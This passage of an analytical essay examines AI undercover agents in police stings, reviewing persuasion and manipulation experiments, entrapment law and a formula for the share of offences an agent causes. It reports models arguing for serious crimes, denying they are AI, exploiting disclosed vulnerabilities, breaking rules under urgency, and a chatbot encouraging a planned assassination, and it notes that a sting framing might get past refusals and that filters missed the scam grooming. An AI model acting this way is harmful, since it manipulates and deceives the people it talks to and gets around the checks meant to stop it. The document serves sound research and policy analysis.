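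The experiment with the slowed AI measured only opinions, and nobody repeated the donation test at human speed. Facts appear to be what changes opinions, but in the petition experiments they were not especially effective at getting people to sign. So a speed limit could reduce an agent's effect on beliefs and do much less to its effect on behaviour, since an agent can press someone to act by offering 9,000 dollars and setting a deadline, without making 37 factual claims.

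### Advice about a £97 prize

A November 2026 experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had a very different result. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Only about 420 of the 572 participants made the decision, because the rest were advisers.

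On average, people who talked to the AI chose to give £25.80, those who talked to a person £28.30, and those who had no advice £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing.

### Why one AI raised donations and another did not

The model in the Save the Children experiment was told to obtain donations, while the one in the lottery experiment was told to give advice and stay on the subject. When Maier and colleagues asked the lottery model directly how it would divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it explicitly or implicitly affirmed the participant's own plan 87 per cent of the time, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'. It put very little pressure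 on participants, so there was little reason for donations to change.

A shopping experiment better isolates the effect of the AI's goal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot, after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of participants chose one. With the same interface, 61.2 per cent did when the chatbot was instructed to steer people towards those books.

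Forbidding an AI to manipulate people may make less difference than removing its goal of influencing them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave a model a hidden aim in conversations about public policy. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, and did so in 30.3 per cent of its replies. The other was told not to deceive anyone, and used such tactics in 8.8 per cent. Both made people more willing to sign a petition than one-sided information cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In conversations about finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures of belief. Still, a police force that rewards an agent for incriminating replies shouldn't expect a ban on manipulation to keep the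 agent from causing wrongdoing.

Sample size explains much less. A study of about 420 people can miss a small effect, and the lottery results are compatible with a modest fall in giving. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, was between a fall of about £10 and a rise of about £1. The study would almost certainly have detected an increase as large as the one for Save the Children, which would have been about £20 on this prize.

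The cost of the act could matter, but it is hard to say which donation cost more. Lottery donors promised up to £97 that they would probably never win, while Save the Children donors gave up pennies they already had. Other evidence suggests that people are easier to persuade when the act costs them nothing. In the policy conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but did not significantly increase donations from a bonus. In their finance conversations, though, it made people more likely to invest a bonus of about a pound, so a small cost does not always stop people from being persuaded.

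The two experiments also differed in disclosure. The researchers told the lottery participants whether their adviser was an AI, although more than a third of those with a human adviser did not believe they had talked to a person. Participants in the Save the Children experiment were not told whether they were talking to an AI. This difference seems a weak explanation for the different results, because warnings had little effect in the shopping experiment. When Salvi and colleagues told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one, down from 61.2 per cent, but the drop was not significant.

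When the AI was told to hide any attempt at persuasion, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7 per cent, still well above the 26.8 per cent for neutral descriptions. Participants were also worse at identifying the promoted books. An undercover agent always has to conceal its purpose, so this condition is probably the closer parallel.

Participants in the lottery experiment who had an adviser first stated how much they intended to give, and wanting to keep to that amount may also have held them back. The amount they stated strongly predicted their final decision. Of these explanations, the adviser's lack of a goal has the most direct support.

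### From paid volunteers to suspects

In nearly all these experiments, participants were paid and had agreed to hold a conversation. A stranger on a forum can ignore or block Marta, as some of the sellers did with LURE, so the average effect on everyone an agent contacts will be smaller than the effect on those who stay and talk. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is the main obstacle to using AI persuasion outside a paid survey.

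The conversations were also short, mostly between four and 15 minutes, and none included a four-day silence followed by a better offer. There is a little evidence about how influence develops from one message to the next. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI. Roughly half barely changed their opinions. The others changed theirs a lot at the start, then drifted part of the way back. If behaviour follows the same course, capping the length of conversations would prevent little of the harm. But the study covered fewer than a hundred such conversations, most of them four exchanges long, and it measured beliefs, which may predict actions poorly.

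Repeated contact can also weaken an AI's influence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people answered quiz questions for money while a partner argued for a right or wrong answer. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a well outdated model, 67.5 per cent of the time and paid human persuaders 59.9 per cent. The AI's influence declined during the quiz as its unreliability became apparent, while the human persuaders' influence did not. A suspect has no such chance to become wary, because he learns that Marta has misled him only when the police arrive.

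Another gap is that none of these studies had an AI befriend someone using a false life story. The shoppers and the lottery participants who had an AI adviser knew they were talking to an AI, and the quiz-takers knew they might be. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested this on a very small scale. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18 per cent (about four). The two partners recommended different apps, the volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each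 partner, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The result shows that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week and then obtain a favour, but the percentages are too uncertain to generalise.

The experiments differ most from Daniel's case in what people were asked to do. Signing a petition, giving away a few pence and choosing a book are all lawful, and most people would surely be much harder to talk into selling their employer's customer records. But Marta offered Daniel thousands of dollars, while the charity experiments asked people to give money up, so the effect in a case like his could also be larger than the published ones.

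Even a much weaker effect could matter in a large operation. Suppose an agent's pressure raised the share of people who sell stolen records by 0.4 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the 19.7-point effect that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured for petitions. In ten thousand conversations, about 40 people would sell who would have refused a plain offer.

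## Experiments on AI conversation and dishonest or harmful conduct

The 0.4 percentage points in that example are a guess. Petitions and charity donations are too different from crime to give the real number, but some other studies are more relevant. Researchers have used AI to change what people consider wrong, to encourage them to lie for money, and to befriend them under a false identity before asking for a favour. Other researchers have tested how readily AI models will argue for a crime.

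### Making an act seem less wrong

Marta told Daniel that nobody would get hurt and that the insurer hardly deserved his loyalty. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's arguments can change moral judgements. Their 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, read short descriptions of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

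When a participant had first rated an act above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, which is the direction Marta needs. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of these acts fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 straight after it, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When the first rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. The ratings of the 26 people this applied to changed more, rising from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the neutral cases barely changed.

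The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. Regression to the mean might also explain the change in ratings. Someone who gives an unusually high rating once will tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in that same direction, towards the middle. Ratings of the neutral cases started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. The researchers report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but having the chatbot push some of the high ratings higher would have been a more convincing check.

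Even if the drop is taken at face value, participants still rated the acts well on the immoral side of the scale. The arguments for leniency also did not significantly change how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

A second experiment concerned the principles behind such judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules that nobody may break, and the other argued for whatever produces the most overall well-being. The 124 participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more.

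Each group moved towards the principle its AI had argued for. The groups' difference in attachment to rules was 0.90 standard deviations after the conversations and 0.53 two weeks later. Their difference in attention to consequences fell from 0.98 to 0.73 over the same period. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered the answers they had reached with the AI. In a second study, the shifts also affected how people evaluated public policies.

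"Nobody gets hurt" is an argument from consequences. The people who heard such arguments from the AI gave consequences more weight but did not become less attached to rules. Daniel may have sold the records while still believing it was wrong, which would be consistent with this result.

If these shifts last, they make predisposition harder to prove. Two weeks after his arrest, Daniel may tell detectives that the sale did no harm. A prosecutor would present this as his long-held attitude, though he may have picked it up from Marta.

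Neither experiment gave anyone a chance to do wrong. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so changes in moral judgement may also predict conduct poorly.

### Selfish choices and lies for money

An experiment published in 2024 came closer to studying wrongdoing, because its participants could lie to earn more. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, two of whom worked on the experiment, report in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) that people lied more after reading AI-written advice to be dishonest. Maier and colleagues note in their review of this research that advice from human writers also increased lying.

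The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest because participants read a finished text they could not question, whereas an undercover agent can respond to objections. It still shows that encouragement can increase dishonesty even without a relationship, a false story or a long conversation.

Köbis and others later studied people who give AI systems instructions. These people cheated more when they could delegate a decision to an AI than when they made it themselves, and more when they gave the AI a goal than when they had to write explicit rules for it. Leib and colleagues' explanation is that a goal leaves the method vague, and people use the vagueness as an excuse. A police officer who tells a conversational agent to obtain evidence of a sale, and leaves the methods to the agent, is in a similar position.

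Other researchers studied live conversation. Maier and colleagues found no significant effect on a charitable choice when the AI had no goal beyond giving advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covered a much wider range of choices, with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including dividing money with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an AI, to a version instructed to be more flattering, or to nobody before making their choice.

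The ordinary AI flattered participants, offering 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, and the AI also brought people closer on moral tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the AI to push people further apart. The more flattering version moderated choices less, but it did not make them more extreme than they were without a chat.

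This is some reassurance about mirroring, the technique the postal inspector used on Jacobson. Agreeing with a person may not be enough, on average, to push him further than he would have gone alone. But Conlon and Schwardmann's AI also supplied information and considerations that people had overlooked, while Marta left out anything that might have made Daniel stop, such as the likely prison sentence.

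### How onlookers judge a person who was encouraged

The 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues studied people who judge a selfish act. A small group of decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, from a person or from GPT-4, recommending one of the two options. Another 633 people, the evaluators, then learned what a decision-maker had chosen and what the advice had been. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

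| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Encouragement reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a person or an AI, although the evaluators held decision-makers more responsible for following an AI.

If jurors react similarly, a defendant who was encouraged can expect some sympathy but will still bear most of the blame. He gets that sympathy only if the jury learns about the encouragement, which the agent's report on Daniel left out. Judging by the figures for generous advice, a man who carries on after a warning from Sweetie 2.0 will probably look worse than one who was never warned.

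The comparison with a jury is loose, because the evaluators were setting a small fine for lawful conduct and knew only which option the advice had favoured. A juror who read Marta's messages about the rent might react more strongly.

### A week with a false friend

The romance-baiting study that Gressel and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 is the experiment most like a long undercover operation. After a week of chat, 46 per cent of the volunteers installed an app at the AI partner's request and 18 per cent at the human partner's.

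Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had drawn from the playbooks of real scammers. The human partners, from a university, had six hours of training. The AI partner used two commercial models and additional software that broke long replies into short messages, added typing errors and delayed the answers by minutes. The software could also restart the conversation if the volunteer went quiet, though under a tighter limit than Negobot, since another model first had to determine that he had not signed off for the day.

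The volunteers sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. They rated it higher than the human partner for emotional trust and connection, but its lead in reliability was not statistically significant. One described it as "a very good listener". The AI may therefore have obtained more favours because people liked it and had spent more time with it, rather than because it argued better, so a transcript of such a week might contain little that looks like persuasion.

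The study compared two false friends and had no condition in which a stranger made the request, so it does not show how much the friendship contributed. Some of the volunteers might have installed the app for anyone who asked politely. The 46 per cent is therefore not a persuasive effect in the sense of the petition experiments.

Automatic monitoring would probably not have caught the preparation. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations that contained only the trust-building stages of a scam, and ran them through three companies' content filters. The filters flagged some messages, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment. Every message was harmless when read alone. In a separate test, the researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona and asked them 300 times whether they were an AI, and the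 models denied it every time.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in South-East Asia. Low-level workers there spend weeks winning a victim's trust, then hand the victim over to senior staff, who ask for money. A volunteer group that prepares Daniel for a detective would divide the work the same way.

### One real offence

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts an English court case in which an actual crime followed encouragement from an AI. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail had long conversations with a companion chatbot called Sarai. When he wrote that he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him.

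According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The chatbot encouraged the offender as an overeager informant might have, though it had no goal of its own and was not collecting evidence.

Chail had a mental illness and announced the plan himself, so he may have acted no matter what the chatbot replied. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a flattering AI did not make choices more extreme is weak evidence about his case, because it is an average over 1,500 paid participants in short tasks and can hide a strong effect on a few vulnerable people.

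### Why nobody has run the direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a conversational agent can induce people to commit an actual offence. The available evidence has an awkward pattern, in which the comparison gets worse as the conduct gets closer to crime:

| Evidence | What people did | Distance from an offence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Rated other people's misconduct | Nobody acted | Neutral chat |
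| Conlon and Schwardmann | Made choices about money, some affecting others | The rules allowed every choice | No chat |
| The 2024 study of advice and lying | Lied for extra pay | A lie inside an experiment | Other kinds of advice |
| Gressel and colleagues | Installed an app for a supposed friend | The app was harmless | A human partner, but no stranger |
| The Chail case | Set out to kill the Queen | None | None |

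Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot ethically justify inducing real harm in an experiment, and cite the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. A successful experiment on inducing crime would turn some participants into offenders, and there might be victims too. Researchers normally make up for deceiving participants by explaining the purpose afterwards, but that would not return stolen data or cancel a criminal charge.

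Undercover police already do things to suspects that an ethics board would forbid researchers to do to volunteers. Police can justify this because they may catch someone who is harming others, but researchers can't. Even for police, that justification does not cover people who had no intention of offending, who are the people the missing experiment would study.

Researchers have found several partial substitutes, including fiction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed an invented everyday situation with an AI that had a hidden incentive, then learned of the incentive and rated how wrong it was. Studies like this can safely include more serious conduct, but they may exaggerate how easily people give in, because agreeing to a crime in a story has no real consequences.

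Another method is to have participants consent in advance to being deceived. The AI in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) was allowed to lie to get people to choose a given answer. Its instructions stated that each participant had signed a waiver accepting possible deception and would learn the correct answer afterwards. This method may understate the effect, because a person who has signed such a waiver is on guard and Daniel was not.

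Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to donate to an invented organisation. To hide that it was invented, they stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look it up. The choices felt real, but none involved breaking the law.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) starts from the criminologist Edwin Sutherland's theory that people learn crime by communicating with others, who teach them both the techniques and the excuses. Marta taught Daniel both when she suggested sending fifty rows and told him that nobody gets hurt. The paper notes that experiments with real rule-breaking are rare, and it studies AI agents in place of people. The researchers scripted one agent to admit to cheating, report the problem honestly or stay silent, and could then examine whether other agents adopted its justification. However, AI agents don't risk losing a job or going to prison,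 so their behaviour can't be used to estimate how often people would behave the same way.

### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Nobody can measure caused offences directly in this way, and searching an agent's messages for manipulation is not a safe substitute. Nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, show why a transcript without manipulation doesn't prove that the agent caused no offence.

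They define rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that a person can examine, and manipulation as bypassing a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a group that only read one-sided information cards.

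To measure propensity, they had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- disparaging outsiders;
- making people doubt their surroundings;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

As the previous section described, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled its use of manipulative tactics but made no significant difference to what people in the policy conversations believed or did.

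The individual tactics had mixed results too. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to agree with it or take the action it promoted. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged outsiders or created doubt about their surroundings. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. In a sting, the most manipulative messages may likewise appear in the conversations that fail.

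The AI's effectiveness also varied by subject and country. It was most effective in conversations about investments and least effective in those about health, where the version that was not supposed to deceive did worse than the information cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. A police force therefore cannot assume that an agent that proved harmless in one setting will be harmless in another.

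The Seventh Circuit's list of inducements consists mostly of tactics that a judge can look for in a transcript, which suits a court deciding whether the police behaved acceptably. Akbulut and colleagues similarly regard manipulation as wrong in itself, even if it fails. But counting manipulative messages does not measure how many people offended because of the agent. An agent could cause many offences by asking friendly questions about when and how to send a file, while another could threaten and flatter everyone it met without changing what any of them did.

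### Will a model argue for a crime?

An agent can cause an offence by persuasion only if its model will try to persuade. Developers train models to refuse to help with serious crimes, but Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, found that this training often did not stop models from trying to talk people into them. A police force that expects the training to stop an agent from doing this to a suspect may therefore be mistaken.

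Researchers instructed models to convince somebody of a statement and recorded whether the model tried, regardless of success. Another model played a person who disagreed. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to calls for murder, torture and human trafficking. GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with 100 of the most harmful acts, but when asked to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

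Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30 per cent of the most harmful cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. The models tried less often as conversations went on, because they drifted onto other subjects. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o to ignore its safeguards, it refused at most 3 per cent of the time in any harmful category.

When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to argue for posing as a teenager to exploit minors, it instead defended police stings that use fake profiles. The evaluator counted this as no attempt to argue the assigned position. The distinction was sensible, but it also suggests that an operator might get past a refusal by describing any message to a suspect as part of a lawful sting.

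Selling customer records is a much milder offence than the worst ones on this list, so models would probably argue for it more readily. The percentages are out of date, because the newest models in the study date from mid-2025 and companies have since released far more capable ones. But the test is easy to repeat, since the code is public and a run takes about ten minutes on a commercial model. A police force could use it to test its own agent's model before anyone messages a suspect.

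### Pressure to succeed

Refusing a bad task and behaving well during a task are separate abilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, had eight models from 2023 and 2024 attempt 472 unethical persuasion tasks and scored their use of each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 to 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks but was among the heaviest users of these tactics in those it accepted. The comparison is not quite fair because each model was scored only on the tasks it accepted, but it still gives a police force reason to examine how an agent behaves after accepting a role.

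The researchers also tried 100 tasks with ethically neutral goals, which are closer to an instruction such as "find out whether he has records for sale". They added pressure, such as a deadline or a penalty for failure, to see whether the persuader would behave worse. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.29, and from 0.22 to 0.32 against a simulated person who disliked conflict. Offering the persuader a benefit made little difference, with an average of 0.25 compared with 0.24. The differences are small and come from one old model talking to another model, so they are weak evidence that pressure alone makes an agent unscrupulous.

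Knowing a person's weaknesses had a larger effect. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a description of the other party's vulnerabilities, its scores in the neutral tasks rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping, although nobody had asked it to exploit those vulnerabilities. Daniel himself told the agent about the rent, and the agent used that information in its next message.

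*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a newer study, found a stronger effect of pressure, though on a different kind of conduct. It put agents in charge of simulated purchasing decisions, with rules to follow. The paper describes a manager's authorisation as a "total override" of those rules and urgency as a "universal bypass", and it found no model reliable enough for real use. Breaking a purchasing rule is very different from pressing a reluctant man to commit a crime, but an instruction to accept his first refusal is also a rule, and a senior officer who writes that the case has to be finished tonight supplies both the authorisation and the urgency.

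## Measuring how many reported offences the agent caused

A police force that receives an agent's reports needs to know how many of the reported offences would have happened without the agent. That number depends on both who the agent talks to and how hard it pushes them.

### The caused share

Suppose an agent approaches a large group of people. Let p be the share of them who would have committed the offence anyway, and d the share of those offenders whom the agent catches. Let q be the share of everybody else whom it leads into offending. The caused share, meaning the proportion of reported offences that the agent caused, is then:

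caused share = (1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + pd]

The numerator is the number of people who offended only because of the agent, and the denominator is the number of people it reported. The formula is valid only if all the reported offences took place, so a police force has to remove false reports separately.

In an invented example, an agent offers to buy customer records from 10,000 people, 1 per cent of whom would have sold some anyway. It catches 60 per cent of these 100 sellers, or 60 people. It also leads 2 per cent of the other 9,900, or 198 people, into selling. The force receives 258 reports, and the agent caused the offences in 198 of them, or 77 per cent.

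A seller is 30 times as likely as anyone else to take the agent's offer, but only one person in 100 is a seller. If the agent makes the offer to everyone, most of those who accept will not be sellers.

Now suppose the force approaches only people who have recently advertised records, and 30 per cent of them would have sold some anyway. The same agent sending the same messages then has a caused share of 7 per cent. The table gives results for both groups, and for an agent twice as persuasive, with d at 60 per cent throughout.

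| Would have offended anyway (p) | Others led into offending (q) | Offenders caught | Offences caused | Total reported | Caused share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 60 | 198 | 258 | 77% |
| 1% | 4% | 60 | 396 | 456 | 87% |
| 30% | 2% | 1,800 | 140 | 1,940 | 7% |
| 30% | 4% | 1,800 | 280 | 2,080 | 13% |

Persuasiveness matters most where suspicion is weakest, because there are few real offenders compared with the people the agent could lead astray. When p is 1 per cent, doubling q raises the number of offences the agent causes for each offender it catches from about three to nearly seven. When p is 30 per cent, the agent still catches more than six offenders for each offence it causes, even with q doubled. To keep the caused share below 5 per cent, the agent could lead astray at most three of the 9,900 people in the weakly suspected group, but 94 of the 7,000 in the more strongly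 suspected group.

Even when the share is low, the agent can harm many people. The 140 people in the third row would not have offended if the agent had left them alone, and catching 1,800 others does not undo the harm to those 140.

Pressing harder can also lower d. McAdams (2005) points out in *The Political Economy of Entrapment* that an offer that is too generous makes an experienced criminal suspect a trap, while a naive person may accept it. If doubling q in the weakly suspected group also cut d to 40 per cent, the caused share would reach 91 per cent.

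q also depends on who is listening to the agent. McAdams describes a Washington State case in which a police informant went to meetings for recovering addicts, "trolling for targets" in the court's words. He met Amy Lively there, who was 21, had no criminal record and had attempted suicide weeks before. She moved in with him and, by her account, he asked her every day for two weeks to sell cocaine to a friend, who was a police officer. An agent that finds its targets in a place like that will have a much higher q than the same agent on a general forum.

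### Hay's version of the calculation

Hay reached the same result in 2005 by a different method. In his model, the odds that a person caught in a sting is a real offender equal the background odds multiplied by the sting's diagnosticity. The background odds reflect everything known about the person apart from his response to the bait, such as old convictions or things he has told others. Diagnosticity is how many times as likely an offender is to take the bait as a non-offender, or d divided by q.

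For the weakly suspected group, the background odds are 1 to 99 and the diagnosticity is 30, so the odds that a reported person is a real offender are 30 to 99. That is a probability of 23 per cent, so the caused share is 77 per cent.

Hay's examples show how much diagnosticity can vary. If an officer asks a stranger for a large quantity of cocaine on the spot and the man takes it out of his pocket, he is almost certainly a dealer, because hardly anyone else carries that much. Taking a chance to steal a lot of cash at little risk is much weaker evidence that someone is an offender. If an agent begs or threatens people until they give in, diagnosticity can fall below one, and giving in is then evidence that the person is not an offender.

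How to interpret Daniel's reluctance therefore depends on whether most people who refuse, fall silent and then sell for 9,000 dollars are cautious sellers or clerks in debt. An operator with thousands of logs could start to find out by checking which of these people had sold before.

The model also shows a gap in the objective test of entrapment, which ignores the background odds. An agent with a diagnosticity of 30 might well pass the test whether it caused 7 or 77 per cent of the offences it reported.

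McAdams gives a harsher example, in which one person in 1,000 is an offender, the sting catches every offender, and 5 per cent of the others accept. Testing 1,000 people then catches one offender and about 50 non-offenders, so 98 per cent of those caught would not have offended otherwise. If only 0.1 per cent of the others accept, that share is still about half. In his figures, at the 5 per cent rate, offenders exceed 95 per cent of those caught only when half the people approached are offenders.

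He uses these numbers to argue that courts cannot sort individual defendants this way. Police with enough evidence to raise the odds that far would hardly need the sting, and "we never really know the false positive rate" (his term for q). This is a serious objection to convicting a particular person based on such a calculation. It is a weaker objection to an estimate for a whole operation, which can be useful without proving anything about any one person.

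### What "would have offended anyway" means

The value of p for a group depends on several choices, although it appears in the formula as a plain fact. Hay counts a person as an offender if he would have committed the same type of offence had the police never targeted him. To meet this test, the person must have had a real opportunity as well as a motive. Hay admits the line between offenders and everyone else is artificial.

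The force has to choose the period over which it counts offences. Judge Posner once wrote that a sting is economical if it induces someone "to commit sooner a crime he would have committed eventually". "Eventually" sets no time limit, and more people would offend over a lifetime than over a year, so a force that counts over a lifetime will get a higher p and a lower caused share. A year seems a reasonable choice for selling records, because people's jobs and debts change. More important, the force should fix the period before it sees the results.

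The opportunity matters even more. Hemant Lakhani, the clothing merchant in the missile sting, spent a year trying and failing to obtain the weapons he had promised. The undercover officers then sold him one, and a judge sentenced him to 47 years. According to McAdams, the US attorney responsible for the case admitted he did not know whether Lakhani could ever have bought missiles on his own.

An agent can cause offences even if it applies no pressure and its offer is identical to a real one. Suppose one clerk in 10 would sell records if a broker offered the usual price, but real brokers reach only one clerk in 20 each year. Of 10,000 clerks, about 50 would sell in an ordinary year. An agent that made the usual offer once to all 10,000 would report 1,000 sellers, about 950 of whom would not have sold that year without its offer.

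Levanon (2016) bases a general objection on this point in *The Law of Police Entrapment*. The expected number of offences is the number of opportunities multiplied by the chance of taking each one. An undercover offer adds an opportunity, so it nearly always raises the expected total, even for people who already offend. The main exception is a dealer with more customers than he can serve, because a sale to a decoy replaces a sale to somebody else.

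Levanon also objects to dividing people into those who would have offended and those who would not. If one person has a 40 per cent chance of offending and another 60 per cent, it is hard to see why a sting wastes resources on the first but rightly exposes the second. Levanon finds no explanation in Hay's model for why a high chance of offending justifies the police in raising it further.

McAdams draws a different lesson from the same difficulty. Many people would commit a crime only if they met a rare golden opportunity, and he calls them probabilistic offenders. Punishing ten people who each had an even chance of offending prevents five crimes on average, so it is not pointless. He suspects that nearly everyone would commit some offences, such as pilfering from an employer, under conditions that could really arise. If so, a defence that protects only people who would never have offended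 may protect hardly anyone.

The caused share can accommodate these objections if p is an average. If ten people each have an even chance of offending within the year, five would be expected to offend anyway, so if the agent gets all ten to offend, it caused five of the offences. A police force can use this to estimate how much extra crime it is producing, but not to identify which five offences the agent caused or to answer Levanon's question about what justifies raising anyone's chances of offending.

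People who lean towards an offence but would not commit it unprompted are the easiest to misclassify. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 people who would not have sold resent their employers and talk about selling records, but would never do it on their own. The agent persuades 90 of them and 108 of the other 9,000, so it causes 198 offences. If the force assumes from their earlier talk that the 90 would have sold anyway, the calculated share of offences caused by the agent drops from 77 to 42 per cent. The petition experiments suggest that this group could be large, because conversation increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the cause.

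### Ways to estimate p and q

Random assignment gives the best evidence about the effect of pressure. Half the people receive a passive agent, which makes one plain offer and accepts the first refusal. The other half receive an active agent, which keeps trying. If 40 of 5,000 people sell to the passive agent and 130 of 5,000 sell to the active one, pressure caused at least 90 of the 130 offences, or 69 per cent.

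The comparison misses anyone who sold to the passive agent but would not have sold at all without an offer. Estimating how many such people there are would require a third group whom the agent never contacts, and most of that group's offences would go unseen. Because the outcome is rare, a trial would also need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.6 to 1.0 per cent.

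Researchers cannot ethically run this trial on strangers. They can run it on volunteers with lawful tasks to learn which of two agents pushes harder, but the resulting percentages are not values of q. The 19.7-point effect on petition signing, for example, is not a reliable guide to how many clerks would sell records. A force that already uses an active agent could switch a random half of its conversations to the passive version, so that nobody faced more pressure than before. This would be defensible only if the active version were lawful and the force were ready to abandon it.

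The real market is a second source of evidence. Allen et al. (1999) argue that it is useful to distinguish people by whether they respond to "real world, market level inducements". Investigators could collect real brokers' offers from seized phones and the forum, then compare the agent's offers with them on price, deadline and how often the broker returns after a refusal. If brokers typically pay 2,000 dollars and give up after one message, an agent that offers 9,000 on its second attempt isn't testing whether someone responds to market-level inducements.

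Such a comparison can show that an offer was unrealistic, but even a realistic offer may reach people whom no broker would have contacted. Investigators also need to know how often real offers arrive, and who receives them. Seized phones are a poor guide because they belong to people who dealt with brokers, so they omit clerks who ignored an offer or never received one. Surveys could provide some of the missing information if people answered honestly.

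Operators can also replay their agent against simulated targets, usually other language models playing suspects. This is cheap and harms nobody, but the simulated person may not react as a human would. Moore and colleagues tested this for changes of opinion. An ordinary language model playing the target moved towards a naive persuader's position, while a simulator that tracked a set of connected beliefs moved slightly away from it. The choice of simulator also changed which persuaders ranked highest. An AI judge rated how human-like the responses were out of 100, giving the belief-tracking simulator 81, real participants 80 and the ordinary model 65.

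They covered debating topics, so even a good simulator of this kind would not give a usable value of q. Replays are much better evidence about the agent, because its messages are real even when the target is simulated. A thousand simulated refusals will show how often the agent tries again, invents a deadline or offers more money.

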